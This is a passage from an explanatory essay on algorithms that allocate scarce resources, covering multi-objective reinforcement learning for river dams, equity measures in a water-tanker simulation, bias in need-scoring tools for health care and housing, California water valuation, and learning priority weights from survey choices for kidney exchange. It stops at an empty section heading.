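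Researchers have seen the same effect in models of real water systems. *Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2024) used the Eastern Nile basin to compare building principles of justice into the search with applying them afterwards as a filter. Building in a utilitarian principle improved the system's overall performance. An egalitarian principle produced more varied solutions, and a principle that gives priority to the worse-off produced sharper trade-offs.

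In *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems*, Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti (2023) added an equity score to a search that had covered only floods and irrigation at Lake Como in northern Italy. The score measures how unevenly the lake serves four interests, including recreation and the river's ecosystem. The search then found more compromises, and recreation and the ecosystem did better even though neither was a separate objective. But the results depended strongly on how the researchers converted each interest's outcome into a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, so choosing weights late still leaves earlier value choices in place.

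### The Nile benchmark

Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, tested how well general-purpose learning programs find such a front on a realistic problem. Their model covers four dams on the Nile system: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. Each month for 20 years (240 steps), the program decides what percentage of water to release from each dam. The state consists of the four storage levels and the month.

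There are four objectives: Egypt's irrigation shortfall, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, the number of months in which the water behind the High Aswan Dam stays high enough to generate power, and Ethiopia's hydropower. The first two measure Egypt's and Sudan's claims as shortfalls against their demand, so they take that demand as given. Flood protection for Sudan, which the researchers mention as a possible benefit of the Ethiopian dam, is not an objective.

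Yang and colleagues compared three learning programs with evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search, a specialised method from water management. It starts with a flexible formula that turns reservoir levels into releases, then simulates many settings of the formula's parameters, combines the best ones and discards the worst. Yang and colleagues count this method as a form of reinforcement learning too, so the comparison is mainly between general and specialised learning.

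The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region between the set of policies found and a reference point, which the researchers choose to represent a poor result on every objective. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), policies at (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding one at (2, 2) raises it to 6. A larger hypervolume means the set contains better policies, a wider range of them, or both.

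According to the volumes in the paper's table, the best learning program, GPI-LS, reached 68 percent of the specialised method's hypervolume, while PCN reached 10 percent and CAPQL 1 percent. However, the learning programs each had only 200,000 simulated months of training. The specialised method had 20,000 evaluations, or 4.8 million months if each evaluation ran through all 240 months.

The same team repeated the comparison in *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), giving every method 48 hours of computing. On the Nile, GPI-LS reached 90 percent, PCN 28 percent and CAPQL 20 percent, so the earlier 68 percent understates what the best general program can do there. On the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, with six objectives and a decision every four hours, the best of the three reached only 18 percent. Two rivers and three programs are too few to be conclusive,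 but the results suggest that adding claimants makes the search much harder.

On the Nile, the specialised method produced 845 policies on average and GPI-LS 28. Osika and colleagues suggest that the shorter list may be easier for decision-makers to handle. But it also has wider gaps between policies, and a minister can't choose a compromise that falls in a gap.

Even a policy that scores well may not be adopted, because dam operators are often reluctant to hand control to formulas whose parameters have no physical meaning. Ritter and colleagues therefore searched over rules that operators already understand, such as a target level for the wet season, and used 12 parameters to run five Colombian reservoirs in simulation. They concede that such rules may perform worse than more flexible formulas.

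### A tanker truck and four villages

In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024), Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues studied a smaller problem in which readers can see exactly what goes wrong. In their simulation, a tanker truck carries water during a drought to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. The truck holds 60,000 litres, unloads in multiples of 15,000, takes about an hour per leg and may return to refill only when empty. Some roads are one-way. The villages use water at different rates, and each uses more when it has plenty.

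The researchers defined equity as one minus the Gini index of water per person, so a score of 1 means everyone has the same amount. The test begins with no water in the smallest village, 300 litres per person in the next smallest and 200 in the two large ones. It ends after the truck has delivered three million litres, or 50 full loads.

The first policy picks the move that gives the highest equity immediately afterwards. The researchers chose it as the baseline because, as they read the law, equity must hold at all times in a drought. Equity fell during the run and averaged 0.71. The truck never visited the smallest village, so its 25 people had no water throughout.

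This follows from how the index is calculated. At the start, 25 people have no water, but equity is already 0.943 because they are only about 1 percent of the population. The smallest possible delivery would give each of them 600 litres, far more than anyone else has, and equity would fall to 0.936. A rule that looks one step ahead therefore sends the truck elsewhere. But their village uses 100 litres per person an hour when it has more than 350 litres per person, so its stock would drop to 300 within about three hours. If the other villages stayed at their starting levels, equity would then be 0.950, higher than before the delivery.

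The learning program kept a table of estimates of the long-run equity that would follow each move in each kind of situation. It corrected these estimates over 30,000 simulated runs. When choosing a move, it could accept an immediate equity up to 0.1 below the best available. This policy averaged 0.84.

A second learned policy had a floor of 0.7 on equity. The program subtracted a penalty for every step below the floor. The penalty started at zero so that the program could explore, and it rose as training went on. This policy averaged 0.81 on equity and brought water to all four villages. It never fell below 0.7 in the test, while the learned policy without a floor did so for one hour and the step-by-step policy did so many times. The floor lowered average equity by 0.03 in that run.

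The researchers then tried 1,000 random starting points, and the floor looked less useful. Both learned policies averaged about 0.82 and spent about 5.6 percent of steps below 0.7. A third policy, trained with neither the floor nor the 0.1 limit on immediate losses, did better, at 0.86 and 3.65 percent. Training with the floor helped mainly when the researchers later tightened that limit to 0.01 without retraining. The policy trained with the floor then averaged 0.84 and spent 3.56 percent of steps below 0.7, while the two trained without it averaged less than 0.81 and spent at least 18 percent of steps below 0.7.

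The floor also doesn't guarantee everyone a minimum amount of water, although most people would expect it to. If some people have no water and everyone else has equal amounts, the Gini index equals the share who have none. An equity floor of 0.7 therefore allows up to 30 percent of the population, about 700 people here, to go without water. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the Spanish minimum of 100 litres per person per day, but their program uses it only to sort water levels into bands. A floor in litres for each village would set a minimum directly.

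More recent methods address the short-sightedness in different ways. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) takes a policy that has learned to maximise total benefit and uses its long-term estimates to steer each decision towards fairness, without further training. In its idealised form, it measures the gain in fairness by comparing payoffs immediately before and after a decision, because optimising a whole sequence takes too much computing. It could therefore still pass over a delivery that makes payoffs less equal at first but more equal later. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trains a neural network on entire sequences of requests, so unfairness at the end of a sequence can change how the network handles the beginning.

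### Averages that hide bad months

The Nile model counts the months in which the High Aswan Dam can generate power. A policy that fails in 24 of the 240 months gets the same score whether those months are scattered over 20 years or run consecutively, leaving two years without electricity. The tanker policies have the same weakness, since a policy with a high average can still have hours of severe inequality. An objective that measures the longest or deepest shortage would tell such policies apart, but the designer has to think of it before training.

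Averaging across possible weights can hide a neglected claimant. On the Susquehanna, Osika and colleagues also scored each set of policies by its expected utility, the average satisfaction of users with many different priorities. CAPQL nearly matched the specialised method on this measure, scoring 989 against 1,012, although its hypervolume was only 3 percent as large. It had done well on everything except recreation.

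*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests asking directly whether a system systematically disregards some people over a long series of decisions. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) builds this check into training. It records individuals and groups, computes measures of fairness over time and shows the people in charge how much performance they would lose for each measure before they choose a policy. Its tests on hiring and fraud detection showed that fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between individuals, or the reverse. In the tanker experiment, for example, an index calculated across individuals barely reflected that a whole village was dry.

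Protecting the worst-off over time need not sacrifice much value. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) deals with cases that arrive in batches, so the program must commit resources before it knows who will come next. The researchers drew cases at random from a household survey. With mild fairness settings, a planner who knew all the cases in advance kept over 98 percent of the value achievable without fairness requirements. The program that decided as cases arrived reached at least 90 percent of what that fair planner achieved, and it avoided the worst outcomes. But random draws from a survey are an easier test than a drought, in which many people's needs rise together.

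### Penalties that can be traded away

Designers often express a limit as a penalty, which has the same weakness as a large weight on household water. In the dam problem of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for learning programs, the objective adds up daily terms that include meeting demand and avoiding overflow. If an overflow subtracted 10 points and a day of full supply added 1, a policy would score higher by letting the dam overflow once to gain 11 more days of full supply. *MARLIN* (2025) defines reservoir safety as the expected number of times that water exceeds a safe level, with extra weight for populated areas. This measure counts an excess of one centimetre the same as an excess of one metre.

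Even a legal minimum can become one objective among several. Federal regulators require minimum flows below Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna to protect fish. In the benchmark, the average shortfall against these flows is one of six objectives, alongside hydropower revenue and weekend recreation. A program can then produce policies that break the requirement to earn more revenue.

Simulators treat physical limits more strictly. In the reservoir model of *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026), if a program tries to release more water than the reservoir holds, only the available water is released. Designers can protect a minimum flow in the same way, with a fixed rule that corrects the learned policy's decision before the gates move. The Susquehanna toolkit lets designers set minimum and maximum releases for environmental and regulatory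 reasons, so they decide whether to treat a legally required flow as a limit or an objective.

Strict limits can make learning harder. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) compares training with no condition, a soft condition and a hard condition at the edge of the permitted range. Its test problems include two reservoirs in a row. In one experiment the policy moved quickly to the edge and stayed there for much of the training, especially under the hard condition. A strict limit may also be impossible to meet. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict limit partly because some runs started below the floor and no single move could bring them up to it.

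### Droughts outside the training data

A program learns from the weather its simulator produces. The reservoir model in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* draws each step's rainfall from the same bell curve and makes any negative values positive. If the draws are independent, the chance that any given 12 steps in a row all get less than half the average rain is about 1 in 1.3 million. Real dry months come in clusters, because a winter without snow affects the river until autumn. The model is meant for testing algorithms, not for planning a dam, but a policy trained on it would have trained on almost no long droughts.

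Historical records are useful only for the conditions they cover. The Colombian study by Ritter and colleagues used inflows from 2002 to 2015. A 14-year record has about a one in four chance of containing a 1-in-50-year drought.

A policy may fail suddenly when conditions differ from those in its training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that small changes in the environment can cause this. It describes a remedy called distributionally robust learning, which looks for a policy that does well under the worst conditions within some distance of those in the simulator. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), an ordinary policy's performance dropped drastically as conditions moved away from training, and every robust policy did better than it once the change exceeded 0.6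 on the paper's scale. That test had five states and three steps, so it was much simpler than a river basin. The designer also has to choose the distance. For a reservoir, this is much like choosing whether to plan for the median or the dry forecast, since both choices set how much risk to accept.

Another approach is to keep retraining. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes a controller for 14 gates between a fjord and the sea on Denmark's west coast. It learns in a simulation of the site, where mistakes do no harm, and starts learning a new strategy whenever a new weather forecast arrives. The forecasts cover three days, so the controller plans at most three days ahead. The operators of an irrigation reservoir have to decide in April how much water to keep for August, and retraining on three-day forecasts would not help them.

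## Measuring need and ranking claimants

A program that dispatches water tankers can measure need by the litres left in each village. A housing office can't directly measure how badly someone needs a flat, so it estimates need from records or interviews. Scoring tools usually work in four steps. The agency chooses a measurable proxy for need, a statistical model predicts it for each applicant, the software ranks applicants by the prediction, and the agency works down the list until the budget runs out.

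### Choices at each step

The choice of proxy determines what counts as need. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on Peru's household targeting system, which uses administrative data to classify households and help determine who can get social support. Cordella and Gualdi argue that such systems change how a government defines poverty and whom it considers deserving. For example, if the data cover a family's house but not its debts, a family about to lose a good house won't count as poor.

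Predicting need requires choosing a time period. A model that predicts hospital stays within a year will rank different people highest from one that predicts deaths within ten years. Predictive models also learn from institutions' past records, so they tend to be less reliable for people who had little contact with those institutions.

Many tools then put the people at highest risk first, though help would not always benefit those people most. Suppose a monitored bed would lower one patient's chance of getting worse from 90 percent to 85, and another's from 40 percent to 10. Ranking by risk gives the bed to the first patient, and ranking by expected benefit gives it to the second. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Ranking by benefit scored 18 to 25 percent higher than ranking by risk, with equally accurate predictions. A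 higher score was close to guaranteed, because Ferzana scored both rules on much the same benefit that ranking by benefit maximises. Anyone who thinks the sickest have the first claim would reject the scoring.

Near the cut-off, a small difference in score decides whether an applicant gets anything. If a county has 100 flats, the scores of the applicants ranked 100th and 101st may differ by much less than the model's usual error, yet only one of them gets a flat. The agency could draw lots among applicants with similar scores, but it would then have to decide how similar the scores must be.

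### Health spending as a proxy for illness

The classic case of a wrong proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that selected patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and more appointments. The tool used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent.

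The researchers had both the scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy would have missed this disparity. It arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. People who have trouble getting care, or who distrust doctors, have lower medical bills however ill they are.

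To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps were possible. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

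A count of conditions is also a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, which people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of, so the study may have understated the gap. Cost can make sense as a target for an insurer trying to prevent expensive treatment, but it is a bad target for a hospital that wants to help the sickest. The label "high risk" can easily cover both aims.

The manufacturer confirmed the result on about 3.7 million patients. With the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But finding this problem required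 comparing the scores with a measure of illness that the tool was not predicting, because a list of inputs would not have revealed it.

### A homelessness score and its replacement

For years the most common tool for ranking homeless people in the United States was a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. It adds up answers about matters such as health, drug use and past harm, and people with higher totals move up the queue for housing. The score therefore depends on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

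In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The new tool uses county records to predict whether a person who stays homeless will, within a year, enter a psychiatric hospital, go to jail or frequently visit an emergency room. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores than Black clients, and that white clients had received housing services at a higher rate. The new scores were similar across racial groups, and decisions about who got housing followed them more closely than they had followed the old ones.

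The new tool removed a bias from the main score, but the researchers found no evidence that the racial gap in services had narrowed. They point to rules outside the score, such as eligibility based on veteran status or on how long someone has been homeless, and to a back-up questionnaire that the county uses instead of the score when it has too little data on a person. Someone who recently moved to the county or who avoids hospitals may have a short record for reasons unrelated to need.

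### Strict ranking and weighted shares

Even an accurate score can produce large gaps between groups when there is little to hand out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of turning categories of need into places. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. If places run out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance. Let B be the number of places, nᵢ the number of people in category i, and Aᵢ the number in all the categories above it. A person's chance is

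1 if Aᵢ + nᵢ ≤ B

(B − Aᵢ) ÷ nᵢ if Aᵢ < B < Aᵢ + nᵢ

0 if Aᵢ ≥ B

Under weighted shares, each category has a weight wᵢ and gets that proportion of the places. With W as the sum of all the weights, a person's chance is

the smaller of 1 and (wᵢ × B) ÷ (nᵢ × W)

A group's success rate is the average of the chances of success in each category, weighted by the number of the group's members in that category.

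Suppose 100 people apply for housing, 50 from group X and 50 from group Y. Twenty are in high need, 16 from X and 4 from Y. With 60 places, strict ranking by need houses those 20 and leaves 40 places for the other 80 applicants, 34 from X and 46 from Y, who each have an even chance. Group X gets 16 + 17 = 33 places, a success rate of 66 percent, and group Y gets 4 + 23 = 27, or 54 percent. With 20 places, only the people in high need get one, and the rates fall to 32 and 8 percent. Members of X are 1.2 times as likely as members of Y to get a place when there are 60 places and 4 times as likely when there are 20, although the rule ignores group membership.

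The table adds a smaller budget and a weighted rule that reserves 70 percent of places for people with high need and 30 percent for everyone else.

| Rule and number of places | Success rate, X | Success rate, Y | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 60 | 66% | 54% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Strict, 20 | 32% | 8% | 24 | 4 |
| Strict, 10 | 16% | 4% | 12 | 4 |
| Weighted, 20 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 15 | 2.2 |
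| Weighted, 10 | 13.75% | 6.25% | 7.5 | 2.2 |

Under strict ranking, the gap in percentage points is the same with 10 places as with 60, but the ratio more than triples, so an official who tracks only the gap would miss the difference. Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience, because applicants compare their own chances with other people's.

Moon and Guha illustrate this with Toronto shelter data from October 2024, in a hypothetical scheme that houses families before single adults. If only 5 percent of people get housing, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others do. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees are 26 percent more likely to be housed. With weights of 70 and 30, which they chose arbitrarily, the relative difference falls to 13 percent.

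They describe the disparities under strict ranking as potentially explosive, and the ratio has no upper limit in the general formula. In any particular case, though, the make-up of the top category limits it. In the example, the ratio stays at 4 for any budget of 20 places or fewer, but it would be infinite if nobody from Y were in high need.

Weighted shares reduce the ratio by turning away people in high need. With 20 places, six of the 20 people in high need go without while six people in less need are housed. A sudden rise in need makes this worse, because new arrivals share their own category's fixed allotment. If eight more people fall into high need, the chance of being housed in that category drops from 70 to 50 percent, while the chances in other categories stay the same. Under strict ranking with 60 places, all eight would be housed, and the chance for the other 80 people would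 fall from 50 to 40 percent.

The weighted rule can be worse for both groups than strict ranking. With 60 places, it sets aside 42 for the 20 people in high need, so 22 stay empty unless the agency has a rule for reassigning them. If they stay empty, as in Moon and Guha's simplified model, the rates are 47 and 29 percent, and the ratio is higher than under strict ranking. If they go to the other 80 people, the result is the same as under strict ranking.

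A ratio of 4 doesn't prove that the ranking is unfair. If the score is right, group X has four times as many people in high need, and the agency meant to house them first. But an error in the score can do more damage when places are scarce. Suppose the tool has missed six people from group Y who are in high need. Each would still have an even chance of a place if there were 60, but no chance if there were only 20.

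### The value of water in California

Some claimants have no score because the data do not cover them. A dispute about Californian water shows how this can happen even in careful work. Rafey (2026), in *Measuring Water Misallocation in California*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, asks whether the state's water goes where it is worth most. Farms use 70 to 80 percent of that water, and trades in a typical year move less than 1 percent. With so few prices to go by, Rafey needed a proxy for the value of water, and he used crop revenue:

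value per acre-foot = (tons per acre × price per ton) ÷ acre-feet of water per acre

If an acre of trees yields one ton worth $4,000 and needs four acre-feet of water, the water is worth $1,000 per acre-foot. Rafey (2025), in a preliminary draft of the same paper, applied this calculation to fields across the state, using satellite-based crop maps, local weather and county records of yields and prices. Water was generally worth more south of the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, where farmers grow more almonds, pistachios and oranges, than north of it, where they grow more rice. In the few recorded trades, the median price was also higher in the south, at $147 per acre-foot compared with $65 in the north.

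In the Los Angeles Times, the climate researchers David Sathuluri and Marco Tedesco accept the evidence but object to considering only efficiency. They argue that this kind of analysis covers people who already have water, capital and legal recognition, and leaves out farmworkers, rural communities with contaminated groundwater, and tribes whose claims sometimes predate the state. They warn that AI models built to optimise economic efficiency on such data would deepen the existing pattern.

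In the *Online Appendix for “Measuring water misallocation in California”*, Rafey keeps water rights registered for irrigation and drops pending ones, among others. A tribe whose claim the state has not yet recognised therefore has no entry. Of 1,101,450 reports on wells, he keeps the 99,246 for agricultural irrigation, which excludes household wells. In droughts, Californian farmers pump more groundwater, the water table falls and nearby household wells fail, mostly in low-income and Latino communities. The revenue formula counts the crop without subtracting anything for the failed wells. Rafey acknowledges that accounting for the wider costs of overpumping would make the misallocation look worse.

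Rafey treats farmworkers as an expense, subtracting the cost of hired and contract labour from revenue along with other growing costs. He estimates these costs as county averages, so if two counties have the same crop revenue and other costs, water looks less valuable in the one where farms pay more in wages. Economists have a good reason to subtract wages, since workers could usually earn money elsewhere, but that reason is weaker in a farm town with few other jobs.

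Like health spending, the proxy partly measures past access. Rafey finds that areas with more water rights from before 1914 tend to get more value from their water and to have more orchards. He explains that secure water makes it worthwhile to plant trees that take years to pay off. This counts against the common belief that holders of old rights waste water, but it also means that an optimiser that sent water wherever revenue was highest would favour places that had secure water in the past. Sathuluri and Tedesco call this inherited advantage.

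Rafey cautions in his paper that differences in revenue per acre-foot do not prove waste, because pulling up an orchard or planting a new one is expensive. In a preliminary estimate that accounts for planting costs, the long-run value of a secure water right is only about 10 percent higher in the south. The paper also treats the minimum flows that protect the Delta's ecosystem as limits on trade, so almond growers cannot buy the water reserved for fish.

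Other economists have evidence that trading water can help people, including some outside the market. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga found that a groundwater market in southern California brought large net benefits, measured through land values, and appears to have raised groundwater levels, which should also help neighbours with shallow wells. Ellen Hanak of the Public Policy Institute of California, quoted in The Daily Economy's *California’s Water Crisis Isn’t a Drought—It’s Bad Policy*, argues that paying holders of old rights to move water encourages them to cooperate. But the gains may be modest. Hagerty (2025), in *Transaction Costs in Water Markets*, estimates that removing the costs of arranging trades in surface water would be worth 1 to 3 percent of the state's annual spending on water. Hackett, Green Nylen and colleagues (2026), who reviewed studies of such gains, caution that the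 models simplify social, institutional and environmental conditions.

Efficient irrigation and safe drinking water compete less than the dispute suggests. California Coastkeeper Alliance's *California’s Water System Wasn’t Built for You* puts the number of Californians without safe drinking water at 750,000 to 900,000, while Sathuluri and Tedesco say more than a million. At 100 litres a day each, a million people need about 30,000 acre-feet a year, roughly 0.1 percent of what the state's farms use. Guaranteeing that minimum would reduce crop production by almost nothing. The agency would still need data on where those people live and what is wrong with their water. Many of them need a treatment plant or a deeper well, which reallocating water between farms won't provide.

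## Learning people's values from their choices

An agency can estimate the weights in an allocation formula from people's judgments instead of having officials pick them. In this method, called preference elicitation, researchers show people pairs of cases, such as two villages waiting for a water tanker, and ask which should come first. They then find the weights that best reproduce the answers and use them in the allocation rule. Participants don't need a theory of fairness to answer, and many can choose between two particular villages even if they could not say how many residents should outweigh a day without water.

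### From choices to weights

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each case a positive score p. The chance that someone picks case i over case j is

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) explains the model with three imaginary patients and 100 judgments on each pair. Patient A is chosen over B 63 times and over C 72 times, and B is chosen over C 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so A's score can be set at 1. The best-fitting scores are then 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These imply counts of 64, 71 and 59, which aren't exact because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three percentages.

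To cover cases that nobody has judged, researchers put weights on features instead of scoring whole cases. The logarithm of the odds is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two cases:

ln(pᵢ ÷ pⱼ) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Suppose a survey about water tankers yields a weight of 0.8 for each day without water and 0.2 for every hundred residents. Village A has been dry for three days and has 200 residents, so its total is 2.8. Village B has been dry for one day and has 900 residents, so its total is 2.6. The difference of 0.2 gives odds of about 1.22 to 1 for A, so the model predicts that 55 percent of people would choose A. The weights also imply that one more day without water counts as much as 400 more residents, though no respondent stated that trade-off.

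A case's score measures how consistently people choose it over others, not how much more it matters. If two villages are alike except that one ran out of water an hour earlier, 99 people in 100 might send the tanker to that village first. Its score would then be 99 times the other's, even though everyone thinks the two needs are almost equal.

### A test on kidney exchange

A committee often sets the priority weights in a kidney exchange, and outsiders may find it hard to see how. Freedman and colleagues tried to replace the committee with a survey. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions for considering it and 10 against. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 mentions for and 5 against, and other health problems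 had 44 for and 9 against. The researchers had given age as an example in the question, which probably raised its count, but they expected the effect to be small because age had been a common answer in earlier informal rounds.

A second group of 289 people then judged pairs of patients who differed only in those three characteristics. Each characteristic had two levels, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

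| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
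| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

An optimiser that maximised the sum of these scores would save one patient of the first kind rather than seven others, one of each remaining kind, because the lower seven scores add up to only 0.48. The survey answers don't support that choice, since every question compared one patient with one other. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches again, with that number as a constraint, for the solution with the highest total score.

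Using the scores to break ties had a large effect in simulation. Over 20 runs of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients of every kind. The version with scores matched about the same share overall, but matched the first kind of patient nearly twice as often as the last. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Patients who were easy to match were matched at about the same rate whatever their age or drinking.

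The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. So for breaking ties, the survey only needed to produce the right order. A rule that trades one claim off against another, as most water formulas do, would also depend on the sizes of the weights, which are harder to estimate and interpret.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and they want participants to have expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Such advice matters in any survey of this kind because the fitted weights mix participants' values with their medical guesses. A participant who gives lower priority to the cancer patient may think that a shorter life has a weaker claim, or may overestimate how dangerous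 the cancer is.

Other projects have changed who answers and what they compare. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared possible destinations for a donation on features such as travel distance and local poverty. The researchers fitted a separate model for each participant and counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. When the national organ network in the United States was designing the points score it introduced for lungs in 2023, it asked patients, professionals and the public to compare criteria directly, such as medical urgency against expected survival. A committee set the final weights. Comparing criteria takes fewer questions than comparing pairs of cases, but it makes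 people judge importance in the abstract.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once and treat the answer as the person's view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by running up to ten sessions with the same people over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

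In the second study, participants chose the same patient more than 99 percent of the time when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. On three pairs that divided the participants, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would depart from their usual answer about 41 percent of the time, so the participants' answers were far from random. But only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs.

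People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 on one pair. They changed their answers most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals, which suggests that they found these cases close.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent depending on the pair of patients, and was higher when each patient had several points in their favour. Instability could be higher among the public, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions, and they may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

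The fitted weights also changed between sessions. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, simple models fitted to two sessions by the same person agreed on 83 percent of all possible pairs of patients. The researchers also fitted models to an artificial participant that followed one strict rule throughout, and those agreed on only 89 percent. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights precisely. An agency that fits weights to a single short survey should expect different weights if it runs the survey again.

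Pooling many people's answers removes some of this noise, but it leaves a bias. Suppose 70 percent of people steadily favour village A over village B, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14 percent of the time by accident. The survey will show 64 percent for A, since 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 is 0.644. However many people take part, the estimated odds will be about 1.8 to 1 when they should be 2.3 to 1. A still ranks above B, so a tie-breaking rule would be unaffected, but a rule that uses the size of the weights would understate how strongly people favour A. The bias will also differ from one pair to the next, because people give more accidental answers in close cases than in easy ones.

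### What a simple model misses

A weighted sum can predict someone's choices well and still misdescribe how they choose. For example, a participant might always pick the patient with more dependents and consider years of life gained only when the number of dependents is equal. If the years differ by at most 25 throughout the survey, a formula that gives 30 points per dependent and 1 point per year will match all of the participant's answers, so no accuracy test within that range could distinguish the formula from the participant's actual rule. But if one patient has one more dependent and the other would gain 40 more years, the participant still picks the patient with more dependents, while the formula scores the other patient higher.

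The kidney-exchange scores depart less from simple weights. Among 30-year-olds, heavy drinking cut the score to 0.103 and cancer cut it to 0.236. If each drawback had a fixed weight, a young patient with both would score the product, 0.024, and 26 percent of people would choose that patient over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. The score fitted directly to that kind of patient is 0.036, which implies 34 percent. People seem to have counted the second drawback a little less when the first was present. The majority choice is the same either way, but a designer who needs the exact percentage would get it wrong by using fixed weights.

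Some people think that two patients have equal claims and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of language models' kidney choices, emphasises that indecision is a normal part of human judgment in these cases. A survey with only two options records that indecision as a preference, and if the person chooses the other patient a week later, as instability. This matters for an allocation system because a public that regards two claims as equal has in effect asked for a lottery or a shared supply.

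Fitted models also represent some people better than others. Keswani and colleagues grouped their participants by how steady their answers and their fitted weights were. The largest group, 153 people, was unsteady in both, and 147 people were steady in both. Models trained on one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers narrowed that gap to 5 points, but only because it made more errors for all groups. If an agency builds its rule from such models, the rule will reflect people with firm and simple views more faithfully than people who weigh many things at once.

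### Learning what a value means

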